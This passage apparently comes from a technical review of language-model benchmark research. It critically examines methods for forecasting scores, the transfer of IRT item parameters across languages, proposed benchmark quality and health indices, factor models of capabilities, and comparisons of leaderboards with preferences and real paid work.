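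Other work on predicting scores has the same gap. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses absolute error to compare methods for estimating a score from a few new answers and for filling in scores on tests that a model never took.

### Models unlike those used for fitting

Krumdick and colleagues split the models at random, so each new model had close relatives among the 55. Several came from the same families, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. But leaderboard readers most want forecasts for a new model that is stronger than any before it.

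The method could fail there because of how it treats questions that all 55 models got wrong. There is no way to tell how difficult such a question is, so the method predicts that every new model will get it wrong too. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 30 of which no earlier model solved, and a new model solves 20 of those 30. Its forecast would be 20 points too low even if the predictions for the other 70 questions were perfect. The error would also be largest for the best models, so several new leaders could get nearly the same forecast.

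Specialised models are also hard to predict. The hardest was Qwen2-Math 7B, which was trained for mathematics. A high score on a few mathematics questions suggests high general ability in most models, but not in a model specialised in mathematics. Using several abilities rather than a single general one greatly reduced the prediction error for this model, even with 16 questions.

Evidence on reasoning models is limited. Krumdick and colleagues left them out of the main study because of their cost and many settings. In a small additional check, they used 8 tasks to estimate Claude Sonnet 4.6's abilities and 8 others to test the forecasts, which were not significantly less accurate when the model reasoned at length. However, one model can't represent all reasoning models, and the test tasks included GSM8K, where a strong model's score is easy to predict because it is close to 100%.

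*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) looks for signs that a forecast is likely to fail, using 133 benchmarks. It examines whether errors depend on how many scores are already known, how widely they are spread, and whether similar benchmarks exist. It then combines these signs with the disagreement between prediction methods to estimate how reliable each forecast is.

### Questions that no model has answered

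Predicting results on a new question requires estimating the question's properties from its text. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried this with 41 models and three mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500 and the mathematics questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro). They listed 35 abilities, such as handling polynomials, calculating probabilities and breaking a problem into parts. A language model labelled each question with the abilities needed to answer it, and experts checked a tenth of the labels. The researchers estimated each model's 35 abilities from its answers on one benchmark and used those estimates to predict its answers on another.

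The average AUC, calculated across questions for each model separately, was above 0.81 within a benchmark. Between benchmarks, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.81 according to the paper's main text, or from 0.77 to 0.86 according to its abstract.

The comparison with simpler methods is weaker than it looks. Forecasts from a model's overall accuracy and from one-dimensional IRT both had an AUC of 0.50, but that score was guaranteed. Every new question received the same neutral difficulty, so both methods gave a model the same forecast on all of them, and identical forecasts always produce an AUC of 0.50.

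It is also unclear whether the ability profiles of individual models improved the predictions. A question that requires calculus and several steps is harder than simple arithmetic for almost any model. The labels alone might therefore separate easy questions from hard ones, as the forecaster in the first example did without being able to tell A from B. If AUC stayed near 0.8 when every model was given the same average profile, the individual profiles would not be helping.

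*Beyond Scores* does provide some evidence that models keep a similar order across benchmarks. For 19 of the abilities, each benchmark had more than ten relevant questions. For 14 of those 19, the rank correlation (rho) between every pair of benchmarks was above 0.5. A single general ability could produce much of that agreement.

Shang, Tang and He (2026) measured both kinds of AUC in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*. They used 11 sets of questions from HELM, on subjects from mathematics to facts from Wikipedia, and represented the meaning of each question as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A multidimensional IRT model learned how the embeddings relate to success on one set, then predicted success on held-out questions from that set and on questions from the other sets.

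Within a set, the forecasts were good at identifying both the models that would solve a given question and the questions that a given model would solve. Between sets, forecasts of which models would succeed often remained useful, though this varied a lot with the two sets involved. Forecasts of which questions a model would solve fell much closer to chance. Knowing which models are strong seems to carry over to new subjects better than knowing what makes a question hard.

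This fits the mathematics results if what makes a question hard differs between subjects but is similar across tests of one subject. The two studies also described questions differently, one with labelled abilities and the other with embeddings, which could be part of the explanation.

Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of AUC, the value that only the best tenth of questions or models exceed, so their figures look better than typical performance. This measure also favours methods whose AUC varies more. If a method's AUC averages 0.70 across questions, its 90th percentile is 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.10 and 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Their method consistently beat a simple forecast based on each model's average accuracy by this measure, but that doesn't show it was better on an average question.

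### Item parameters in other languages

Methods that reuse a question's difficulty and discrimination assume that these stay the same in the new setting. Translated benchmarks test this assumption directly, because each question is meant to be the same in every language. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted separate IRT models to each language version of two benchmarks: MGSM, which has 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages, and a 400-question subset of Global MMLU in seven languages. For each benchmark, they used answers from about 100 language models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

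The table shows the average rho between two languages when a parameter ranks the questions:

| Parameter | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Chance of guessing correctly | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Discrimination hardly carried over. Estimates from two separate halves of the models agreed well within each language, so estimation error is not the main reason.

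Question difficulty was more stable, but it still often changed between languages. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, Dhar and colleagues found that 48% of the MGSM problems they tested and 32% of the Global MMLU questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. In Swahili, the Global MMLU share reached 69%.

The models' order survived these changes better than the questions' difficulty did. Dhar and colleagues used IRT to choose the most informative half of the questions in one language, then compared the ranking on that half with the ranking on the full test in another language. They fitted IRT to 80% of the models and calculated rho for the rest:

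| Basis for choosing questions | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch model | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Two-parameter IRT | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Three-parameter IRT | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Average accuracy on each question | 0.95 | 0.88 |

On MGSM, all four methods preserved the ranking almost equally well, although about half of the problems had changed in difficulty. On Global MMLU, the extra parameters made results worse, and choosing questions by the models' average accuracy, without IRT, worked as well as the best IRT model.

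Part of the loss plausibly arose because the formula for information squares discrimination, so a test that selects questions by information relies most heavily on the parameter that transferred worst. The larger part came from the difficulty estimates, since choosing questions by the two-parameter model's difficulty alone reduced rho on Global MMLU from 0.88 to 0.80.

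## How can the validity of a benchmark be measured?

A developer can accurately forecast a model's benchmark score without knowing what the benchmark measures. Validity is harder to quantify than forecast accuracy, because nobody has an independent measurement of an ability such as mathematical reasoning to check the scores against. Researchers have proposed several substitutes. Some use only the benchmark results, and others compare those results with people's preferences or with paid work.

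### Agreement, spread and order within families

Qian and colleagues combine three metrics into a quality score for benchmarks. One is ranking consistency, the average Kendall's tau between a benchmark and the others in its domain. Another is discriminability, which rises as the models' scores spread out:

$$D = \frac{\sigma}{\bar{s}}\sqrt{\text{share of pairs of models more than 2 points apart}}$$

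Here σ is the standard deviation of the models' scores and *s̄* is their average.

The last metric, capability alignment, compares models of different sizes from the same family, such as Qwen3. Qian and colleagues expect the larger model to solve any question that the smaller one solves. If the smaller model succeeds and the larger one fails, they count an inversion. When *r* is the share of comparisons that are inversions, the alignment score is

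$$A = e^{-12r}$$

A benchmark without inversions scores 1. An inversion rate of 5% gives *e*<sup>−0.6</sup>, or about 0.55, and a rate of 10% gives 0.30. Qian and colleagues regard a score above 0.6 (an inversion rate below about 4%) as good and a score below 0.4 (a rate above about 8%) as a sign of serious problems.

The combined score is

$$Q = 0.3 \times \frac{\bar{\tau}+1}{2} + 0.3D + 0.4A$$

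| Benchmark | Average tau | Discriminability | Alignment | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| OmniMath | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ARC | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| SIQA | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

AIME 2024 has the lowest consistency of the 15 benchmarks in the study but the highest combined score. Consistency hardly affects the combined score, because the tau values are close together and the formula halves the differences between them. The consistency term differs by at most 0.04 between benchmarks, while the alignment term differs by up to 0.26.

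AIME's alignment score depends on very few answers. The 11 models form ten pairs within families, so 30 problems give 300 comparisons. The published score of 0.85 corresponds to four inversions. Llama 3.1 8B solved none of the problems, so it could not have caused an inversion by solving one that the 70B model failed. The Llama family therefore got a perfect alignment score automatically.

A benchmark can get a high alignment score simply because it is too hard for small models. Suppose a small model solves 2% of the questions and a large one solves 4%, with no relation between the questions they solve. The expected inversion rate is 1.9% and the alignment score is 0.79. If they solve 50% and 60% instead, again with no relation, the score is 0.09.

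Discriminability also favours hard tests. If three models score 5%, 10% and 15% on one test and 85%, 90% and 95% on another of the same length, the gaps and sampling errors are the same on both. But the first test's discriminability is nine times higher, because the formula divides by the average score. The 2-point limit is also the same for tests of any length. A single AIME problem is worth more than 2 points, so every difference between two models counts, however likely it is to be due to chance.

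### Problems with agreement and alignment as standards

A benchmark gets a higher consistency value when others in its group rank the models similarly, even if they are redundant. In the appendix, OmniMath has an average tau of 0.78 with the other four mathematics benchmarks. Without OlympiadBench, which ranks the models almost identically to OmniMath, the average would be 0.71. Adding an exact copy of AIME would raise AIME's average from 0.67 to 0.73, although the copy would provide no new evidence. A benchmark for a skill that the others don't test would get a low value even if it measured that skill perfectly. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circular reasoning, but respond that they average over several widely used benchmarks and that the other two metrics need no reference benchmark.

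Alignment depends on the assumption that larger models in a family are better. They usually are overall, but not necessarily at every skill. If a larger model has absorbed more popular misconceptions from its training data, questions about them will produce inversions, and a developer who removes those questions will hide a real weakness. Inversions can also come from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, which may partly explain SIQA's low score. Random variation between runs is another possible source, because the paper's list of settings gives a temperature of 0.7, although its main text describes answers generated without randomness.

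Qian and colleagues also chose the constants. For the one in the alignment formula, they compared eight values using five criteria of their own. All eight scored zero on the most heavily weighted criterion, which concerned the score that a typical inversion rate should produce. The value they chose, 12, beat 9 overall by 0.68 to 0.66. Their appendix also lists a second, mostly higher set of alignment scores without explaining the difference. For example, MATH-500 has 0.80 there instead of 0.62. Most of these scores are close to what a constant of 6 would give. With that constant, AIME's lead over OmniMath in the combined score would shrink from 0.045 to less than 0.01.

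Qian and colleagues then used alignment and discriminability to select about 35% of the questions. The ranking on these questions correlated with the ranking on the full benchmarks at a tau of 0.93, but a random selection did almost as well, at 0.91 ± 0.04. The selected questions gave more stable rankings across repeated samples, with an average tau of 0.69 between samples, compared with 0.59 for the full benchmarks.

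However, removing the questions on which small models beat large ones almost guarantees that the expected order becomes more stable. Removing them also raised the average score of Qwen3 32B from 69% to 92% and lowered that of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 33% to 19%. A stricter filter made the ranking perfectly stable but reduced its tau with the full ranking to 0.87.

### An index of benchmark health

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, scored 158 benchmarks, using results that developers had published for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Their index doesn't include agreement with other benchmarks, so it doesn't penalise a test for measuring something new. It is a weighted sum:

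$$H = 0.326\,S_{\text{discrimination}} + 0.357\,S_{\text{headroom}} + 0.316\,S_{\text{impact}}$$

Discrimination combines two measures of how well a benchmark separates models. One is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed score range. The other is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores.

Headroom, which Zhu and colleagues call anti-saturation, is mostly 1 minus an average score that gives stronger models more weight. A fifth of it comes from projecting the trend in scores 30 days ahead.

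Impact measures how widely capable models' developers report the benchmark:

$$S_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{total strength of the models with a reported score}}{\text{total strength of all 117 models}}}$$

A model's strength depends mainly on how often it beats other models on benchmarks other than the one being assessed. Leaving that benchmark out prevents it from gaining weight through models that happen to do well on it.

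HLE came first, with an index of 0.685. AIME 2025 was 16th with 0.495, MMLU-Pro was 57th and GSM8K was 140th. AIME 2025 has one of the highest impact scores, 0.72, but a headroom score of only 0.12 because strong models solve nearly all of it. AIME 2024 did so well in the study by Qian and colleagues partly because it was hard for the 11 models tested. Both results depend on which models were tested.

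None of the three components is direct evidence of validity. A faulty benchmark can appear to have plenty of headroom. If 40% of the answers in its key are wrong, a perfect model will score only about 60%, and the missing 40 points will count in the benchmark's favour as headroom. The error rates in the first version of FrontierMath make this a realistic concern. Impact reflects which results developers choose to publish, and that choice may depend on where their models look good.

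Some benchmarks' ranks are also based on few models. SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, ranked second, although the models with a reported score on it account for only about 3% of the total strength.

A statistical procedure sets the three weights, giving more to components that vary more between benchmarks and overlap less with the others. This limits the researchers' discretion, but a component that varies a lot isn't necessarily important. Zhu and colleagues chose other constants themselves, such as the one-fifth share for the trend, and found that changing that share barely altered the ranking. This stability makes the index reliable but doesn't show that it measures quality.

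As a further check, Zhu and colleagues compared seven benchmarks that researchers widely consider outdated with five that recent model reports still use. The first group averaged 0.225 on the index and the second 0.605. They describe this as face validity, meaning the results look right to people who know the field. Even that may overstate the evidence, because the criteria for grouping the benchmarks, such as ceiling effects and recent use, are close to what the index measures.

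### Separating ability from model size and error

A statistical model of the abilities behind the scores is closer to what psychologists mean by construct validity. Kearns fitted such a model to Open LLM Leaderboard results for 4,395 language models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. It combines factor analysis, which leaves out the size of the language model, with observational scaling laws, which predict results from principal components and so do not account for errors specific to one task.

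Kearns's structured capabilities model includes both size and error. For model *i*, task *j* and capability *k*, it amounts to

$$F_{ik} = w_k \log n_i + u_{ik} \qquad z_{ij} = \sum_k \ell_{jk}F_{ik} + e_{ij}$$

Here *n* is the number of parameters, *w* is how fast a capability grows with size, and *u* is the remainder, which allows two models of the same size to differ in ability. The loadings ℓ and the task-specific part *e* mean the same as in ordinary factor analysis.

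The score *z* is a transformed accuracy. If *s* is the accuracy and *c* is the accuracy of guessing, then, apart from a rescaling for each task,

$$z = \log\frac{s-c}{1-s}$$

On a task with two options, an accuracy of 75% is halfway between chance and a perfect score, so *z* is 0. An accuracy of 90% gives a *z* of log 4, or 1.39. The transformation accounts for accuracy levelling off near chance and near 100%, as it does in item response theory.

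Factor analysis of the untransformed accuracies found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size rests on this difference. But most of the difference came from the transformation. When Kearns transformed the scores and left size out, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. Size also still explains between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the structured model's three factors.

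The comparison of fit is also mixed. With transformed scores, adding size made the model match the observed correlations slightly less well but improved AIC and BIC, two indices that weigh a model's fit against its number of parameters.

Kearns also tested the estimated capabilities on new tasks, leaving each of the 19 tasks out of the fitting in turn. The lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task were used to estimate how it depended on the capabilities, and this estimate was then used to predict the highest 20%.

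| Method | Average squared error on the highest scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model had a lower error than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). A paired test, which compares the two methods task by task, gives a *p*-value of about 0.18 on the published errors. About 70% of the total advantage comes from one task, Temporal Sequences. The results are good evidence that size alone predicts poorly, but weak evidence that the structured model beats observational scaling laws.

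All 19 tasks are multiple-choice parts of one benchmark, so the analysis can't separate ability from skill at that format. Kearns interpreted the factors only after seeing which tasks depended on them. For future work, Kearns recommends confirmatory factor analysis, a stricter test in which researchers specify in advance which tasks should depend on the same factor and then check whether they do.

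### Do questions about one skill rank models alike?

Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same skill convergent validity. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) tested for this agreement with a search tool that covers about 70,000 questions from more than 20 benchmark collections. A user describes a purpose, such as solving puzzles, and the tool finds questions that fit.

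For purposes that already had a dedicated benchmark, the researchers ranked eight models on that benchmark and on the questions the tool found. They kept only purposes for which people had rated those questions at least partly relevant, on average. Their measure of disagreement is

$$\Delta = \tau_{\text{dedicated}} - \tau_{\text{found}}$$

The first term is the tau between the ranking on the whole dedicated benchmark and the ranking on a sample from it that is as large as the set of found questions. This term is meant to allow for the effect of using few questions. The second term is the tau between the ranking on the found questions and the ranking on such a sample.

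The gap was small for some purposes and large for others, and sometimes the models' order partly reversed. Some of the best models on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge came almost last on questions about Hinduism from HellaSwag, where models choose the best continuation of a text.

Diddee and colleagues read the questions and found three recurring causes. The format or scoring rule may differ, as in the Hinduism example. The same label may cover different skills. For example, one puzzle question was to count the non-gold items to the right of a pencil, while another was to help with a crossword. The context may also differ, as between writing a short program and discussing an algorithm in a job interview.

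These examples suggest that some labels are too broad, but that doesn't make either benchmark faulty. Even if the counting question measures counting well, it is irrelevant to a buyer who wants help with crosswords.

The allowance for small samples is also too small. One term compares a sample with the full benchmark, while the other compares two small, noisy samples. As the formula from *STRABLE* implies, a noisy ranking tends to agree less with another noisy ranking than with a precise one. The gap would therefore usually be above zero even if the found questions came from the dedicated benchmark. Comparing two samples of equal size gives a fairer baseline, and Diddee and colleagues report this as a separate check.

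The tool can also expose gaps in content validity. In searches for questions about writing a function, 87% of the results were relevant when the search specified Python, 29% when it specified Java and 10% when it specified Go. A general programming score may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model writes Go. A language model judged the relevance, and in an earlier check its ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

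### Ranking agents by results outside the test

All the measures so far rely on benchmarks to judge benchmarks. Criterion validity requires a result from outside the test. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging leaderboards for agents by the correlation between in-sample rank, on the tasks used for the leaderboard, and out-of-sample rank, on other tasks. They suggest three kinds of other task, using AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for agents that help to maintain industrial equipment:

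- Held-out tasks of the same kinds.
- Tasks about a different type of equipment, for example hydraulic pumps after a ranking on chillers.
- The original tasks with new wording, renamed equipment, shifted dates or irrelevant details.

A correlation describes a whole leaderboard, so it can't by itself put agents in order. For that purpose, Patel and colleagues suggest a score for each agent:

$$PV = \alpha\,\bar{Y} - \beta\,\sigma_{\text{rank}} - \gamma\,\mathrm{IQR}$$

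The first term is the agent's average in-sample score. The second penalises an agent whose rank varies between the three outside tests. The third penalises uneven results across tasks, measured by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores).

The choice of weights can decide which agent wins. Suppose agent X averages 0.80 and ranks first, fifth and ninth on the outside tests, while agent Y averages 0.70 and ranks sixth on all three. The standard deviations of their ranks are 4 and 0. If α is 1 and the last term is left out, X wins by 0.76 to 0.70 when β is 0.01, but Y wins by 0.70 to 0.60 when β is 0.05. The last term, which uses the interquartile range, can also jump. If agents either pass or fail each task, the interquartile range is 0 for an agent that passes 80% of them and 1 for an agent that passes 70%.

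This is a proposal, published in June 2026. Patel and colleagues have not settled the weights or the form of the score, and they leave its validation to future work. They also have no data linking their rankings to outcomes at a working plant, such as how often operators overrule an agent.

The main evidence that rankings might not carry over to new questions comes from a competition on AssetOpsBench with 149 teams. In the planning part, the rank correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69 across 20 teams. In the execution part, it was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result is consistent with public rankings predicting hidden ones fairly well, especially since the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so many were tied.

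Patel and colleagues set four conditions for their concern to hold, one of which is that the correlation must be below 0.85 on at least two of the three outside tests. If it isn't, they will accept that rankings transfer well and that their concern was misplaced. But random error alone could push the correlations that low. Two tests of the same ability, each with a reliability (correlation with a repeat of itself) of 0.8, would have an expected correlation of only 0.8. The planned study therefore needs to measure each test's reliability.

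Measuring validity also requires distinguishing scores from ranks. Patel and colleagues cite a related benchmark on which the pass rate fell from 84% on bearings to 43% on motors, but that drop alone doesn't show that the agents' ranking changed.

### Reweighting questions to match preferences

Instead of judging a benchmark by an outside criterion, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, change the benchmark to fit one. Their method gives each question *m* a weight *w<sub>m</sub>*, so that model *i*'s score becomes

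$$s_i = \sum_m w_m x_{im}$$

where *x* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For every pair in which users prefer model *i* to model *j*, the training reduces the loss

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

For example, suppose users prefer model B to model A, but A solves the first two questions and B solves only the third. If each question has a weight of 1, B trails by one point and the loss is 1.31. Raising the third question's weight to 3 puts B ahead by one point and cuts the loss to 0.31.

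Gutierrez and colleagues applied this to 4,364 models and 21,065 questions from five benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. With more weights than models, the method could match almost any ranking of the models used for training. They therefore trained it on smaller models and tested it on larger ones. The table shows how many pairs of test models each approach put in the preferred order for helpfulness:

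| Smallest test models | All questions weighted equally | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 58% | 66% | 74% |
| 30 billion parameters | 61% | 68% | 77% |
| 70 billion parameters | 54% | 68% | 78% |

The improvement is substantial, because the ordinary average was barely better than chance for the largest models. But Gutierrez and colleagues simulated the preferences instead of collecting them from people using the models. They used reward models, which are programs trained to predict which answers people or other language models prefer, to rate each language model's answers to IFEval, a test of following instructions. They left IFEval out of the reweighted questions.

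The results depended on the reward model. With a different one for helpfulness, the reweighted questions put 62% of pairs of the largest models in the preferred order, no better than the best single task. Anyone using the method for a real application would first have to collect real preferences.

The method could be expensive to apply, because it needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. Selecting informative questions first cut the number needed to 1,500 with no loss of accuracy. Gutierrez and colleagues also found groups of only 20 models that gave results similar to the full set. However, they chose these groups by their results on the test models, so luck probably helped the best ones. They found no way to pick such a group in advance.

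A reweighted benchmark can predict preferences without measuring the ability it is named for. The formula allows negative weights, so a correct answer can lower a model's score. A mathematics question might get a high weight only because the models that solve it tend to come from companies whose models also write pleasant answers. If other companies' models learned to solve it, the weight would no longer help predict preferences.

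### Comparison with real work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's own jobs. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, which was 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

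The gap matters to anyone who would have treated the two models as interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the index is a poor predictor in general. If the index had a correlation of 0.9 with work scores, and those scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across models, two models with the same index score would still differ at work by 17 points or more about one time in six. Estimating the real correlation would take many more than six models, ideally with several close together on the index.

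The grades are also a limited criterion because they cover one organisation's tasks, and another employer might value different things. The verdict depends on the standard too, since two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. Epoch's observations about the failures may be more useful than the averages. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, had trouble identifying the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. Tests of separate questions with known answers give models few opportunities to make such mistakes.

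The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This order is consistent with Epoch's result, but Epoch graded the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so this isn't a second test of the same pair. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome.

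When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, so the index could hardly distinguish between agents. Now that scores have risen, researchers can use it to check whether other leaderboards rank agents in the right order for this kind of work. But developers can prepare for the index as they do for other benchmarks, and the more they do, the less a high score will indicate about performance on projects outside it.
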